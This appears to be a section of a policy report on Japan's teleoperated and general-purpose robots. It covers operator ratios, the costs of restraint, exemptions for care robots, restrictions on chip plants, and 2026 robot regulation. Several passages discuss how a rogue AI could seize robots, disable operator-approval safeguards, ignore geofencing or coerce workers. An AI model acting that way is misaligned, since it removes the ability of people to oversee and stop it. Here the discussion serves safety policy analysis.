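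At a Tokyo cafe run by OryLab, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots that they control from home or a hospital bed. Each person runs one robot, so the cafe needs about as many staff as any other, but some of those staff could not leave home to work. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, describes a research project that aims more broadly to let anyone work anywhere at any time through an avatar robot. For a country with a shrinking workforce, adding workers is as useful as saving labor, though the number of people who want such jobs limits how many can be added this way.

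### Delay and lost connections

Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel through 3,000 kilometers of optical fiber, roughly the distance from Tokyo to Manila. An operator's command and the returning video therefore take at least 30 milliseconds together, and cameras, video compression and network equipment add to the delay. If the total is 200 milliseconds, an arm moving at half a meter per second travels 10 centimeters before the operator sees it move.

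In the 1960s William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, found that people cope with longer delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and moving again. That works for a fallen can, but it makes each rescue slower. If rescues take twice as long, r nearly doubles and an operator can cover only about half as many robots.

Delay causes more trouble when the operator has to feel what the robot touches. Keio University (2026) and the phone company NTT DOCOMO demonstrated stable force feedback over a commercial 5G network. They used a setting that reserves network capacity in advance, so a device does not have to request it before each transmission. This reduces delay in the wireless part of the route, but not the delay caused by the distance to Manila.

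A shelf-stocking robot can stop if it loses its connection, but a robot holding a care home resident halfway out of bed has to finish the move or lower her safely by itself. A connection that works 99.9 percent of the time fails for almost nine hours a year, and a failure in Manila could cut off hundreds of robots at once. Teleoperated robots would therefore need to be fairly autonomous before they could safely lift people, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping them dependent on an operator.

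### Whether operators keep people in control

When r is 1, a person chooses every movement, and a robot without an operator is useless. At r = 0.04, software controls the robot for 24 minutes out of every 25, and an operator with 17 robots mostly sees the ones that have reported a problem. A robot that smoothly did something harmful might never report a problem, so operators at that stage protect people from clumsy robots much better than from software that pursues the wrong goal.

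Remote operators are also poorly placed to notice what their work is for. Lee expects workers to realize when they are helping to build something dangerous and to report it. An operator in another country who sees a site for three minutes, through the camera of a robot that has dropped a part, has much less information to judge by.

Teleoperation also requires robots, and if a person can do useful work through a robot's arms and cameras, better software could send the same commands. If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, a country with millions of teleoperated robots would already have built much of the hardware that self-sufficient AI needs. But if Lee is right that robots have weak hands and need frequent repairs, those faults would limit human operators too, and teleoperation would save less labor.

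Operators also produce the training data that developers lack. Telexistence gives recordings of its operators recovering fallen drinks to Physical Intelligence, an American maker of robot foundation models, so that robots can learn to do it themselves. It also sells recordings to other companies, at prices based on their length and the difficulty of the task, according to Telexistence's *Launching a Robotic Motion Dataset Generation Service in January 2026*. Telexistence and Seven-Eleven are using such data to develop a humanoid called Astra, which Telexistence hopes to put in stores in 2029 (Telexistence, 2025).

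The recordings may become more valuable than the work itself. The Los Angeles Times reports that Encord, a San Francisco startup whose staff steer robot arms through tasks such as pouring coffee, charges up to $1,000 an hour for data. That price covers expensive equipment as well as labor, but it is hundreds of times what an operator in Manila earns in an hour.

Operators may still be needed for some time. In a trial described in AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, engineers trained a large model to pick up colored blocks, and the best version succeeded 45 percent of the time in simulation. A version trained on recordings of Telexistence's real robot never succeeded, largely because the simulated robot's joints did not match the real one's. Reviewers also rejected about half of 183 recordings because, for example, the robot stood idle or picked the wrong block.

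An intruder might take control of a robot through the connection that lets an operator move it from another country. If one person can supervise 50 robots through a single system, an intruder who breaks into it might control all 50. Vermeer and colleagues' worry about hijacking therefore applies more strongly to teleoperated robots than to robots that work offline.

### The price of a minimum number of operators

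Left alone, companies will cut operators as r falls. A government could stop them by requiring at least one operator on duty for every so many running robots. The cost is fairly easy to calculate. Assume that:

- a robot runs 2,000 hours a year at r = 0.04;
- without the law, 18 operators would cover 300 robots;
- an operator in Japan costs ¥1,670 an hour, which is the 2022 advert's wage plus 15 percent for social insurance;
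- an operator in Manila costs ¥280 an hour.

| Robots allowed per operator | Extra operator hours per robot per year | Extra cost per robot, operators in Japan | Extra cost per robot, operators in Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,880 | ¥3.1 million | ¥530,000 |
| 5 | 280 | ¥470,000 | ¥80,000 |
| 10 | 80 | ¥130,000 | ¥22,000 |
| 17 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle case for 2040 has 3 million general-purpose robots, each producing a gain of ¥1.5 million a year, for a total of ¥4.5 trillion. Requiring one Japanese operator per robot would wipe out that gain, and nobody would buy the robots. Requiring one operator for every five robots would cost ¥1.4 trillion a year with Japanese operators and about ¥0.24 trillion with operators in Manila. A ban would cost ¥3 trillion a year, since other machines and methods could replace a third of the gain.

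The rule would also require 420,000 more full-time operators for three million robots, almost as many as the 430,000 extra full-time carers Japan is projected to need by 2040. If the government insisted on hiring the operators in Japan, their labor would offset more than a quarter of the work the robots did.

Most of those operators would have little to do, which weakens the case for the rule. AI physically depends on people only if the robots stop working when the people leave. A law could require robots to halt unless an operator regularly approved what they were doing, but an AI able to take over the robots might also be able to disable that safeguard. The operators could still shut down a faulty robot quickly, and several hundred thousand of them could refuse an order or go on strike.

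A ratio could speed up the end of the dependence it was meant to preserve if the extra operators spent their spare time steering robots to produce training data. Lawmakers could forbid companies to train models on operators' recordings. That would slow the fall in r and preserve dependence more than the ratio would, but companies would also lose the savings from robots that need less help, so the true cost would be higher than the table shows.

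### When the operators live abroad

The extract in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* says that Japan has been cautious about admitting more immigrants, and that Astro Robotics' founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, presents the robots as a way to move physical labor overseas. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) describes the fact that Filipinos do not have to relocate as an advantage.

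Remote operation gives Filipinos who would have stayed in the Philippines another kind of office job. Those who would have moved to Japan can stay with their families, but they give up most of the pay they would have earned there. A worker in Japan paid the ¥1,450 an hour in the 2022 advert would earn an operator's top monthly wage in about 34 hours, though living in Japan costs more. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, told Rest of World that technology companies are in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labor.

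Japan gets the remote operators' work without having to house them, but they don't pay Japanese taxes or pension premiums. Manila also lacks the time-zone advantage that Tokyo's government imagined. It is only one hour behind Tokyo, so someone there has to work through the night to cover Japan's night shifts.

In care homes, the robot would be most likely to need a remote operator's help when a resident was hard to handle, for example during a diaper change. A stranger abroad would see the resident undressed, and the company might keep the recording to train its models. Human carers also see residents undressed, but the residents know who those carers are. Homes could blur the picture or keep robots out of bathrooms, but operators would then be unable to help in some cases. Residents with dementia might not be able to give meaningful consent.

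It would be hard to establish who was at fault in an accident. If a robot dropped a resident, the fault might lie with its software, the operator, the operator's employer, the network or the home that chose to use it. A family in Japan would struggle to sue an operator in Manila who earns $300 a month. Under FamilyMart's contract, a single company supplies the robot, the maintenance and the operators. A simpler rule, modeled on this arrangement, would make that company liable for whatever the robot does, whether or not a person was steering it. The company would then have a reason to employ enough operators and train them properly, even without a legal minimum.

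## Exempting care robots while restricting data centers and chip plants

A legal minimum of human operators would raise the price of every robot, including those that do simple tasks such as bringing tea. A narrower rule would exempt care homes, farms and shops, and bar general-purpose robots from the places where people make and maintain AI's equipment, mainly data centers and chip plants. AI would still need people there, while aging economies could have nearly all the robots they wanted. Whether this would work depends on how easily robots, parts and software move from the exempt workplaces to the restricted ones.

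### What the narrow rule would cost

Japan has about 2.13 million care workers and 1.38 million regular farm workers, a total of 3.5 million before counting construction workers. Suppose that data centers, chip plants and their direct suppliers employ 300,000 people, an invented figure. A real count would depend on which suppliers were included. If general-purpose robots could do 5 percent of the work there, keeping them out would lose the work of 15,000 people, worth ¥75 billion a year at ¥5 million each.

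The conclusion does not depend much on the invented number of workers. With a million instead of 300,000, the loss would be ¥250 billion. Both figures are too high because they ignore the cost of the robots and the other ways companies could get the work done. Keeping general-purpose robots out of every workplace would cost Japan far more, about ¥3 trillion a year in the middle case for 2040.

Chip plants could also keep their single-task machines, and would lose the help of general-purpose robots only with less regular work, such as repairs. The rule would cost owners less at plants where single-task machines already do more of the work.

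But a highly automated plant also needs few people, perhaps few enough to be coerced, as Cotra worries, which weakens the safety case. The tens of millions of people she guesses AI now depends on must include many who work in construction, mining and power generation. A rule confined to data centers and chip plants would let robots replace most of these workers.

A government could widen the rule, but the losses would rise quickly. These estimates use each field's share of the ten million robots in Japan's roadmap and assume that every robot is equally valuable.

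| Robots kept out of | Share of Japan's robots in 2040 | Yearly loss in the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chip plants | 1% (invented) | ¥30 billion |
| Building and civil engineering as well | 7% | ¥220 billion |
| Small-batch manufacturing as well | 29% | ¥880 billion |

Most building sites and workshops have nothing to do with AI, so a rule that covered only the relevant ones would cost less. But those are hard to single out when the same workshop makes parts for both a chip plant and a dairy.

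### RAND's pyramid

The RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues sets out how rules might vary with what a robot can do and where it works. It is mainly about hijacked robots, but many of its measures could also keep AI dependent on people.

The paper arranges these measures in a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. For example, a malfunctioning robot should go somewhere harmless and wait for help, and people should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. Legal tools are at the top, including liability, mandatory standards and outright bans.

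The law's strictness should depend on the robot and the setting. A machine that only vacuums floors needs few rules in an office, but more if it works around vulnerable people or on a military base. The researchers worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run an AI with human-level general abilities. They would consider banning these robots from some sensitive places. Only a few combinations, such as a generally capable robot with a weapon, would be illegal everywhere outside the military.

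Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality. A maker should give a robot only the abilities its job requires, and justify any extra ones to a regulator. A robot that never handles objects would have no hands, and an elder-care robot might have a limited grip so it could not pinch anyone while lifting.

Exempting care robots favors specialized machines, which do less harm if misused and are harder to move to another job. It also gives up much of what makes general-purpose robots worth buying. For example, a care home might need one machine to carry trays and another to turn residents in bed.

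The researchers accept a trade-off. They find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" limits on combinations of abilities, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. Their paper doesn't estimate what any limit would cost or how much risk it would remove, so this is a policy judgment, not a measured result. It is still a reason to doubt that a clever definition could restrict the dangerous robots and spare all the valuable ones.

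They also expect enforcement to be difficult. Makers could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with so many robots. A rule for data centers and chip plants would make inspection easier, since officials could visit a limited number of buildings instead of following every robot.

The two safety arguments have different implications for the exemption. Someone worried about hijacking would want strict rules in care homes, where robots work beside frail people, while someone worried about AI's independence would care more about a locked chip plant, even though robots there might never meet the public.

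### What lawmakers regulated in 2026

Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and China began writing rules for mobile robots in 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to AI's dependence on people. None of the following measures singles out data centers or chip plants.

San Mateo County, California, came closest to a rule based on where robots are used. In August, county supervisor Ray Mueller proposed requiring permits for humanoids in businesses such as restaurants and shops. Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026) reports his concern that the robots could obstruct evacuations and take service jobs, leaving the county with more people to support and less tax revenue. Mueller did not want to ban the robots. In KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, he says permits would help the county track them and the fees would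 help pay for fighting battery fires.

The county has since adopted an ordinance, which took effect on October 29 in its unincorporated areas. According to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*, it covers untethered robots of any shape in businesses that serve the public. Each permit lasts a year and lists the robot and its location, and the business must update it before moving the robot elsewhere. A trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot works in a public area, so remote operators alone would not be enough.

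The business must also plan for any workers it displaces. It can move them to equivalent jobs for at least six months, give them 60 days' notice and four weeks' pay, or pay the county a fee. For someone earning $40,000 a year, four weeks' pay is about $3,100, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to save that salary.

A nursing home might well need a permit under this ordinance, while a data center closed to the public probably would not. This is nearly the opposite of the compromise, which would exempt care robots and restrict data centers.

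The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), adopted a much broader rule in July. New models of foreign-made mobile robots cannot get the authorization they need for sale in the United States unless the Department of War approves them. The FCC cited hacking, surveillance and reliance on foreign suppliers as its reasons. Previously authorized models can stay on sale, and the rule does not affect purchases by the federal government, according to a separate FCC statement.

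According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the definition covers ground robots over 4.4 pounds that have a sensor, a network connection and control software, and that work at a distance from their operator. It excludes medical devices, mobility aids and fixed industrial robots. It does cover robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. A new model of the D1 would therefore probably need special approval before an American nursing home could buy one, whereas a foreign-made arm bolted to the floor of a chip plant would not.

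In October the FCC gave the chipmaker Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. This appears to be the waiver that the law firm Wiley describes in *Covered List Roundup*, the first to allow hardware changes to an already approved robot. If so, the first company to get this relief was in the industry that the compromise would restrict most. Chipmakers have political influence, and governments want their plants to be productive.

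Massachusetts legislators were considering a bill that would regulate how robots are used. It would ban weapons on robots and the use of robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people, with exceptions for defense work and some policing, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Such a law would need careful wording to allow a care robot to hold a confused resident steady.

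The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* that China has drafted a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Every robot would carry a tamper-proof identification number, and all its stored data would have to be permanently erased when it went out of service.

### Four hard cases

A hospital that replaces its robots could sell the old ones to a data center. If Japan had 700,000 care robots in 2040 and each lasted five years, owners would retire 140,000 a year, and diverting 5 percent of them would put 7,000 a year into restricted buildings. Regulators can control such resales fairly well under the exemption. The law could punish the data center for using the robots, whoever sold them, and a permit like San Mateo's would tie each robot to an address. Identification numbers like China's would help inspectors trace a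 robot whose papers were missing. Small suppliers would be harder to police, because inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

It is much harder to stop a chip plant from using a robot foundation model that a developer trained in care homes. The software can be copied to the plant without moving any robots, and the care homes can keep using it. Japan's government wants this kind of transfer between industries. Under its AI Robotics Strategy, companies would deploy robots, collect data from them, use the data to improve the models, and apply the results in other fields. The strategy also calls for common data formats and interchangeable modules for moving and gripping.

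The strategy's list of 18 fields includes care and infrastructure maintenance but not data centers or chip plants. However, the strategy calls for developing some skills across fields that a chip plant's maintenance crew would also use, such as opening valves and taking equipment apart. An industry association, AIRoA, is due to release a test version of a Japanese robot foundation model as open-source software around June 2027. After that, the government could forbid a chip plant to run the model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

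This is good evidence that the government intends skills to spread, but weaker evidence that they will. A model that has learned to hand over a cup may be little use for repairing a vacuum pump. The strategy's planners are betting that enough of the skill will carry over to make sharing worthwhile, and developers short of data have reason to try reusing it.

Care homes could supply a great deal of training data for robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the 100,000 years of data used to train large language models with about one year in the largest humanoid dataset, KQED reports. If 700,000 care robots each worked 1,000 hours a year, they could record 700 million hours of data annually, or about 80,000 years' worth. Much of it would be repetitive, such as recordings of trays being carried down the same corridors, and many homes would refuse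 to share recordings of residents, but 1 percent of the total would still be about 800 years of data.

Keeping care data out of other industries would partly close this route, but it would also hurt care homes, whose robots would improve more slowly if developers could not combine data from care, shops and warehouses.

A robot that repairs power lines raises a different problem, because the same line may serve a hospital and a data center. If data centers used a tenth of a region's electricity, nine-tenths of the benefit of faster repairs would go to everyone else. Banning the robot from this work would prolong outages in aging towns that are short of electricians, but allowing it would remove one of the jobs that AI depends on people to do.

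A government might allow the robot because AI would still depend on people for other jobs. That is reasonable while many such jobs remain, since AI would need all the essential ones done to survive. But the same reasoning would justify allowing each robot that follows. Requiring people to steer the machine, as JR West's operators do, would keep them in the work but save less labor than a more autonomous robot would.

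In the last case, the owner of a fleet installs new software overnight, and robots that could only fetch and carry can now replace parts in a computer, though their buildings and permits haven't changed. San Mateo's ordinance gives a business five business days to report a material change in a robot's use after discovering it. That rule suits a restaurant that moves a robot from the kitchen to the dining room better than an update that changes thousands of robots at once. Such changes also complicate injury law. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* raises the question of what counts as a product's design when the robot keeps learning after its sale.

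Owners need updates to fix security flaws, so blocking them would be a poor answer. According to National Law Review, a remote intruder has already gained access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The FCC therefore lets approved robots receive, until at least January 1, 2029, updates that protect consumers, as Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* explains. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorized charging station. That would make hijacking harder, but it would not stop the owner from adding a new skill.

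Regulators could test major updates to robot software before release and allow urgent fixes immediately. Japan is planning a certification system for robot safety, security and privacy, and the Cabinet Secretariat's policy package would tie government support to certification. The system could also record which jobs each version of the software can do, though the package doesn't propose that.

### Rules on the site, the hardware or the software

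The hard cases seem to need rules with different targets. Regulating the site, for example, addresses resale but does little about a shared model.

| Rule | Cost to care users | Ease of checking | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose robots at restricted sites | Very low | Good at large plants, poor at small suppliers | Modest, and only while owners obey |
| Limits on strength and speed | High for lifting, low for serving | Good | Low for light repair work |
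| Limits on hand dexterity | High for washing and dressing, low for carrying | Good, unless owners swap the hands | Potentially high |
| Limits on onboard computing | Moderate, because robots would rely more on a network | Fairly good | Some against hijacking, little against an AI in a data center |
| Limits on models, data or updates | Moderate to high if improvements slow | Poor once copies spread | High if enforced |

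Limiting robots' strength would be a poor way to exempt care robots while restricting those in data centers and chip plants. Turning a person in bed takes a big machine such as AIREC, while many electronics repairs need more skill than force. In the scenarios where robots spread quickly through nursing homes, a limit that ruled out lifting could deprive the homes of help equivalent to up to 122,000 workers, and it would still allow light, dexterous robots in data centers.

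Dexterity is closer to what AI would need for its own upkeep, and inspectors can check for it easily, as one of Lee's readers pointed out. But the finger work that Japan's roadmap expects from about 2030 would also be valuable in care, especially for dressing and toileting. A government could allow dexterous robot hands only in licensed care homes, though owners could then resell the hands too.

A limit on onboard computing would make a robot depend on outside computers for its more capable software. People who control the data center could then shut those computers down to stop the robot or leave it with simpler abilities. This safeguard would fail if a rogue AI controlled the data center and could send the robot instructions. Care homes would also be more vulnerable to lost connections.

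Software could stop robots from operating near a restricted building. Vermeer and colleagues propose transmitters that signal robots to keep away from vulnerable sites, and a data center could have one at its gate. But an AI that had taken over the robots might ignore the signal. Barez (2026) argues more generally in *AI robots can go rogue* that robots need physical safeguards that work even when the AI model is wrong.

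The same problem limits the site rule. It binds companies, but a rogue AI that had seized the exempt robots would have no reason to obey it. Suppose the rule had kept 1 percent of the world's general-purpose robots from being built, and the AI could redirect all the others. If the number of robots could double in a year, the AI would need about five days to replace the missing 1 percent. Delaying it by years would require restraining the industries the compromise is meant to spare.

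The site rule could do more good by limiting what robots learn. Robots that had never worked in a chip plant would have no practice repairing it, and an AI would have to acquire that practice after people had stopped cooperating. This could take much longer than moving the robots in if Lee is right about tacit knowledge, though the delay would be shorter if Cotra is right that AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

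To protect that knowledge, a site rule would also have to limit the use of recordings from chip plants and data centers to train robots, because developers could learn from cameras worn by workers even if robots were kept out. This limit would barely affect care homes, because their own recordings could still go to the developers of care robots. Chipmakers would bear most of the burden and would have a strong reason to seek waivers.

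## Who would pay, and whether restraint could last

Most of the people who would lose from a general restraint on robots could not hire lawyers to ask for a waiver, as chipmakers can, and many would never know they had lost anything. In the middle estimate for Japan, the loss reaches ¥3 trillion a year by 2040, or about ¥27,000 for each of the 112 million people expected to live there then. The loss would come mostly through slightly higher prices and slower service.

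The government's roadmap puts 7 percent of the robots in care. If every robot is equally valuable, care accounts for ¥210 billion of the loss, or about ¥29,000 a year for each person now certified as needing care. That is probably too low, because it leaves out care that residents would miss without the robots.

### How the loss would be divided

Robot makers and their investors would lose first. Share prices depend on expected profits, so investors could lose money on the day a government announced a restraint, years before any care home went without a robot it would otherwise have had. Both groups are also small, well organized and able to say exactly how much the policy cost them.

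Care and farm workers would keep doing heavy work that robots might have taken over, and this extra strain is more certain than any rise in their pay. Labor shortages should help them bargain for higher pay, but did little for Japanese transport workers after the overtime caps or for American farmworkers after the bracero program ended. Carers' pay also depends on fees set by the government.

In the middle case, taxpayers would bear the loss of up to ¥1 trillion a year in government revenue. They and people who pay care insurance premiums would also face demands for higher care fees. However, the government would save whatever it had planned to spend on robot subsidies.

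A large manufacturer can move production to a country that allows robots, but a workshop with 30 employees usually can't. Small firms also suffer when an employee has to look after a parent, because sometimes nobody else knows the job. *大介護時代における企業の両立支援* (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2025) cites an economy ministry estimate that by 2030 employees' family care will cost a manufacturer with 100 staff ¥7.73 million a year. Robots could reduce only part of that cost.

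The largest figure concerns rural areas. Adnkronos' *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY ’40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (2025), a Jiji Press report, describes an economy ministry projection that Japan's output in fiscal 2040 could be ¥76 trillion lower if depopulated areas lack essential services such as medicine, elder care and shops. That is 25 times the middle estimate for robots, and most of the loss has nothing to do with them. But the ministry expects people to leave when services close, which could damage local supply chains, so a town with one clinic and one shop could lose much more than the value of the work left undone.

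Migrants could gain if governments admitted more of them in place of robots. Their home countries would receive more money from workers abroad but lose carers their own older people may need.

### Relatives who do the work unpaid

When paid care falls short, families provide some of the rest. In Japan about 487,000 people left their jobs over five years to care for relatives, according to a 2012 government survey cited in The Japan Times' *Shortage of nursing care workers* (2014). About 80 percent were women, and only 123,000 of the total had found new work.

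The share of men seems to have risen since. Hagiwara (2016), in *来るべき介護離職リスクに備えて*, estimates that 114,000 people quit to give care in 2015 and that 71 percent were women. The surveys differ in method, but families do rely less on daughters-in-law. Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* reports that children's spouses fell from 22 percent of main family carers in 2004 to 6 percent in 2022. According to The Japan News, half of the 106,000 people who quit in 2022 were in their forties and fifties, when a career is hard to restart.

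Far more people keep their jobs while giving care. Sudo's *「介護の悩みが職場に相談されない」を考える* puts their number at 3.65 million in 2022. It cites a health ministry survey in which only 4 percent of carers said they took their worries to their workplace, and 59 percent had received no help there or none that made a difference. Employers may therefore not know how much a shortage of carers already costs them.

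The economy ministry puts the total cost of family care at more than ¥9 trillion a year by 2030. Over ¥7.9 trillion of this comes from lower productivity among the 3.18 million people it expects to combine work and care, not from people quitting. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on a web survey of 2,100 people, from which the ministry calculated that working carers are 27.5 percent less productive. It implies a loss of about ¥2.5 million a year per working carer.

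If general-purpose robots removed a tenth of that productivity loss, Japan would gain another ¥0.8 trillion a year, which the middle estimate does not include. But the robots would have to work in private homes, where even single-task care machines are rare.

The Bank of Korea estimates that the Korean economy lost 19 trillion won in 2022 because people were caring for relatives, and that the loss will reach 46 to 77 trillion won in 2042, according to The Korea Times. The 2042 loss would equal 2.1 to 3.6 percent of expected GDP. Daum's *Let the central bank handle the reform* adds that the bank expects 2.12 to 3.55 million people to be giving this care. That is about 21.7 million won per person at both ends of the range, so the range comes entirely from uncertainty about how many relatives will have to provide care.

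Relatives step in because hired help is expensive, averaging 3.7 million won a month in 2023, or 63 percent of the median income of people in their forties and fifties. Korea's central bank argued that cheaper foreign carers would let more Korean women take paid jobs, since most family care falls to women. Asia News Network's *Korea central bank report sparks controversy over foreign care worker wages* reports that the bank's proposal to pay those foreigners less set off a dispute. Restraining robots would make that dispute harder to avoid, because Korea would have one fewer alternative.

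### Why restraint is hard to defend

If restraint prevents a catastrophe, no politician can prove it, and skeptics can say there was never any danger. In the earlier illustration, a five-year delay by all the main robot-using countries lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points. A Japanese minister would be asking voters to accept a shortage of care for a one-in-800 chance of averting a disaster, when most of the people protected would be foreigners. The minister would also have to admit that the number was a guess.

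The losses are more visible, but they might not come at once, so restraint is probably easier to adopt than to keep. If useful robots begin to spread in 2030, a government that adopted restraint in 2028 would anger manufacturers, but very few residents would yet be missing out on a robot's help. Later governments would have to answer to those who were missing out in the late 2030s, perhaps after television reports showed robots in another country helping people out of bed.

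American campaigns against data centers show how much local grievances matter. Since August 2025, towns and counties in several states have temporarily banned new data centers, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In a February poll that asked people which of two issues worried them more, they chose utility costs 64 percent of the time. Higher bills gave people a reason to oppose data centers whether or not they feared superintelligent AI.

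Those campaigns have also made broader demands easier to raise. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centers. A care robot does not raise the neighbors' electricity bills, so opponents of robots would need a different grievance to unite the left and right.

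### Who might support it anyway

Sterri and Skjelbred hope to build a movement on the obvious grievance, lost jobs, and they think small-business owners might join the unions if AI threatened their livelihoods. In a labor-short economy, many of those owners are looking for staff and would rather have the robots. Hyundai's union, one of the strongest in Korea, accepted automation in return for promises about jobs.

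Restraining robots could also weaken the movement that was supposed to sustain the restraint. Sterri and Skjelbred want to allow automation until workers are angry enough to demand a ban on dangerous research. They expect a ban on deployment alone to have weak popular support, partly because investors could wait for it to end and try to change public opinion in the meantime. If restraint kept robots out of factories, the workers there would have no reason to be angry at robots. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might still support restraint, because it would protect the manual jobs they were applying for.

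Care users may do little to oppose limits on robots. Many are ill, isolated or living with dementia, and no organization represents their relatives the way a union represents car workers. A woman whose carer comes twice a week instead of three times will probably blame the agency rather than a rule about robots. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain, but only because the people it hurts can't defend themselves.

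Polls suggest that people in these countries fear AI less than Americans do. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Japan and Germany fell in between. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Online polls in China reach mainly educated people in cities, and some may be reluctant to criticize a technology that the government promotes.

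A Japanese government poll in 2013 found that about 65 percent of people would want care robots used if they needed care. That was before anyone had tried a machine like the D1, and people may answer differently once they have seen one make a mistake, such as spilling a drink. None of these polls asked people to choose between care robots and a lower risk of catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how voters would react to restraint.

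### Older voters

By 2040, people aged 65 and over will make up about two-fifths of Japan's voting-age population. If 65 percent of them voted and 50 percent of younger adults did, older voters would cast almost half the votes. Korea will age even further, to more than 46 percent of its whole population over 65 by 2070, according to government projections cited by Draudt Vejares (2025).

Older voters will not necessarily oppose restraint. Only about a fifth of older Japanese people are certified as needing care, and the frailest of them are the least likely to vote. A healthy 70-year-old has a strong interest in good care ten years from now but may not mind whether a robot or a person provides it. Older voters would threaten restraint mainly if care got worse and a party promised that robots would fix it.

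### Robots instead of immigrants

Such a promise would be tempting in Japan, because its government is counting on technology to limit immigration. According to *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028* (2026), the government capped the number of foreign workers at 1.23 million for the five years to fiscal 2028. To set the cap, it started with the number of workers each industry would need, then subtracted those it expected to find at home and those it expected productivity gains to replace.

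Legit.ng's *Japan Announces Top Sector That Will Accept 319,200 Foreigners* gives the calculation for manufacturing.

| Manufacturing, end of fiscal 2028 | Workers |
|---|---|
| Needed | 5,766,900 |
| Available in Japan | 5,083,200 |
| Shortage | 683,700 |
| Covered by productivity gains | 330,900 |
| Covered by recruiting more people in Japan | 33,600 |
| Cap on foreign workers | 319,200 |

Productivity gains cover almost half of the shortage. If a tenth of those gains failed to appear, the factories would need another 33,000 foreign workers, which would put the total a tenth above the cap. Few of the gains before 2029 are likely to come from general-purpose robots, so restraint would change this calculation little. It would matter more when the government sets caps for the 2030s.

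Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for policy on foreigners, already wants a lower cap on foreign workers in the long run because AI may take over many tasks, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte*. If the government lowers the cap and then restrains robots, industries could end up without the robots or the foreign workers they need.

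In the middle case for 2040, general-purpose robots do the work of 1.5 million people. Without them, other machines and methods could do a third of that work. Filling the remaining million jobs with migrants would require almost 40 percent more foreign workers than the 2.57 million Japan had in October 2025.

But Japan's government is considering whether to cap the number of foreign residents, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has promised a basic policy on them by March 2027. Último Segundo's *Japão define nova política para estrangeiros até março de 2027* (2026) reports that the Sanseito party is pressing her for numerical limits. It also cites an August Jiji Press poll in which support for admitting more foreign workers fell below 60 percent, still a majority, while more than a third of people were opposed. The pressure for limits comes from a well-organized minority and from Takaichi's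 coalition partner, which wants to cap foreigners' share of the population, according to Japan Today's *Japan's ruling bloc submits policy proposals on foreign residents to PM*.

Settling permanently is also getting harder. Since October, applicants for permanent residence have had to pay ¥200,000 instead of ¥10,000 and generally show a household income above the Japanese average. But Nippon.com's *Иностранцы в Японии* (2026) reports that the government is still admitting foreign workers to industries that depend on them, and that some workers will find it easier to change employers.

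Japanese businesses are pushing back, and nearly two in three firms that employ foreigners expect problems if they can't hire more, according to a business survey reported in Gazzetta.gr's *Η Ιαπωνία ζητά 11 εκατ. μετανάστες εργαζόμενους*. Swissinfo's *Giappone avvia dibattito su tetto a quota cittadini stranieri* reports that the coalition agreement had already softened an "overall cap" to "quantitative management" to avoid a split in Takaichi's party, where some members listen closely to companies and rural areas short of workers.

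A cap on robots would probably come under the same pressure as Japan's cap on foreign food-service workers. In April 2026 Japan stopped admitting these workers because their number was approaching the limit of 50,000. By October it was planning to admit them again from April 2027 to prepare meals in schools and in medical and welfare facilities. *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes this as an emergency measure. If nursing homes lacked the staff to serve lunch and a robot that could do the work was on sale abroad, a minister would find it very hard to refuse an exception.

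### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Japan and Germany have both given up a valuable technology for safety. The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 led each country to close reactors that could have kept producing electricity.

| | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | All reactors stopped for checks, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015 | Parliament voted in 2011 to close every reactor by the end of 2022 |
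| Estimated cost | ¥3.6 trillion of extra fuel in fiscal 2013 | €3 to €8 billion a year |
| Later polls | 51 percent for restarts in February 2023 | 59 percent against the exit in April 2023 |
| Outcome | 15 of 54 reactors restarted by early 2026 | The last three closed in April 2023 |

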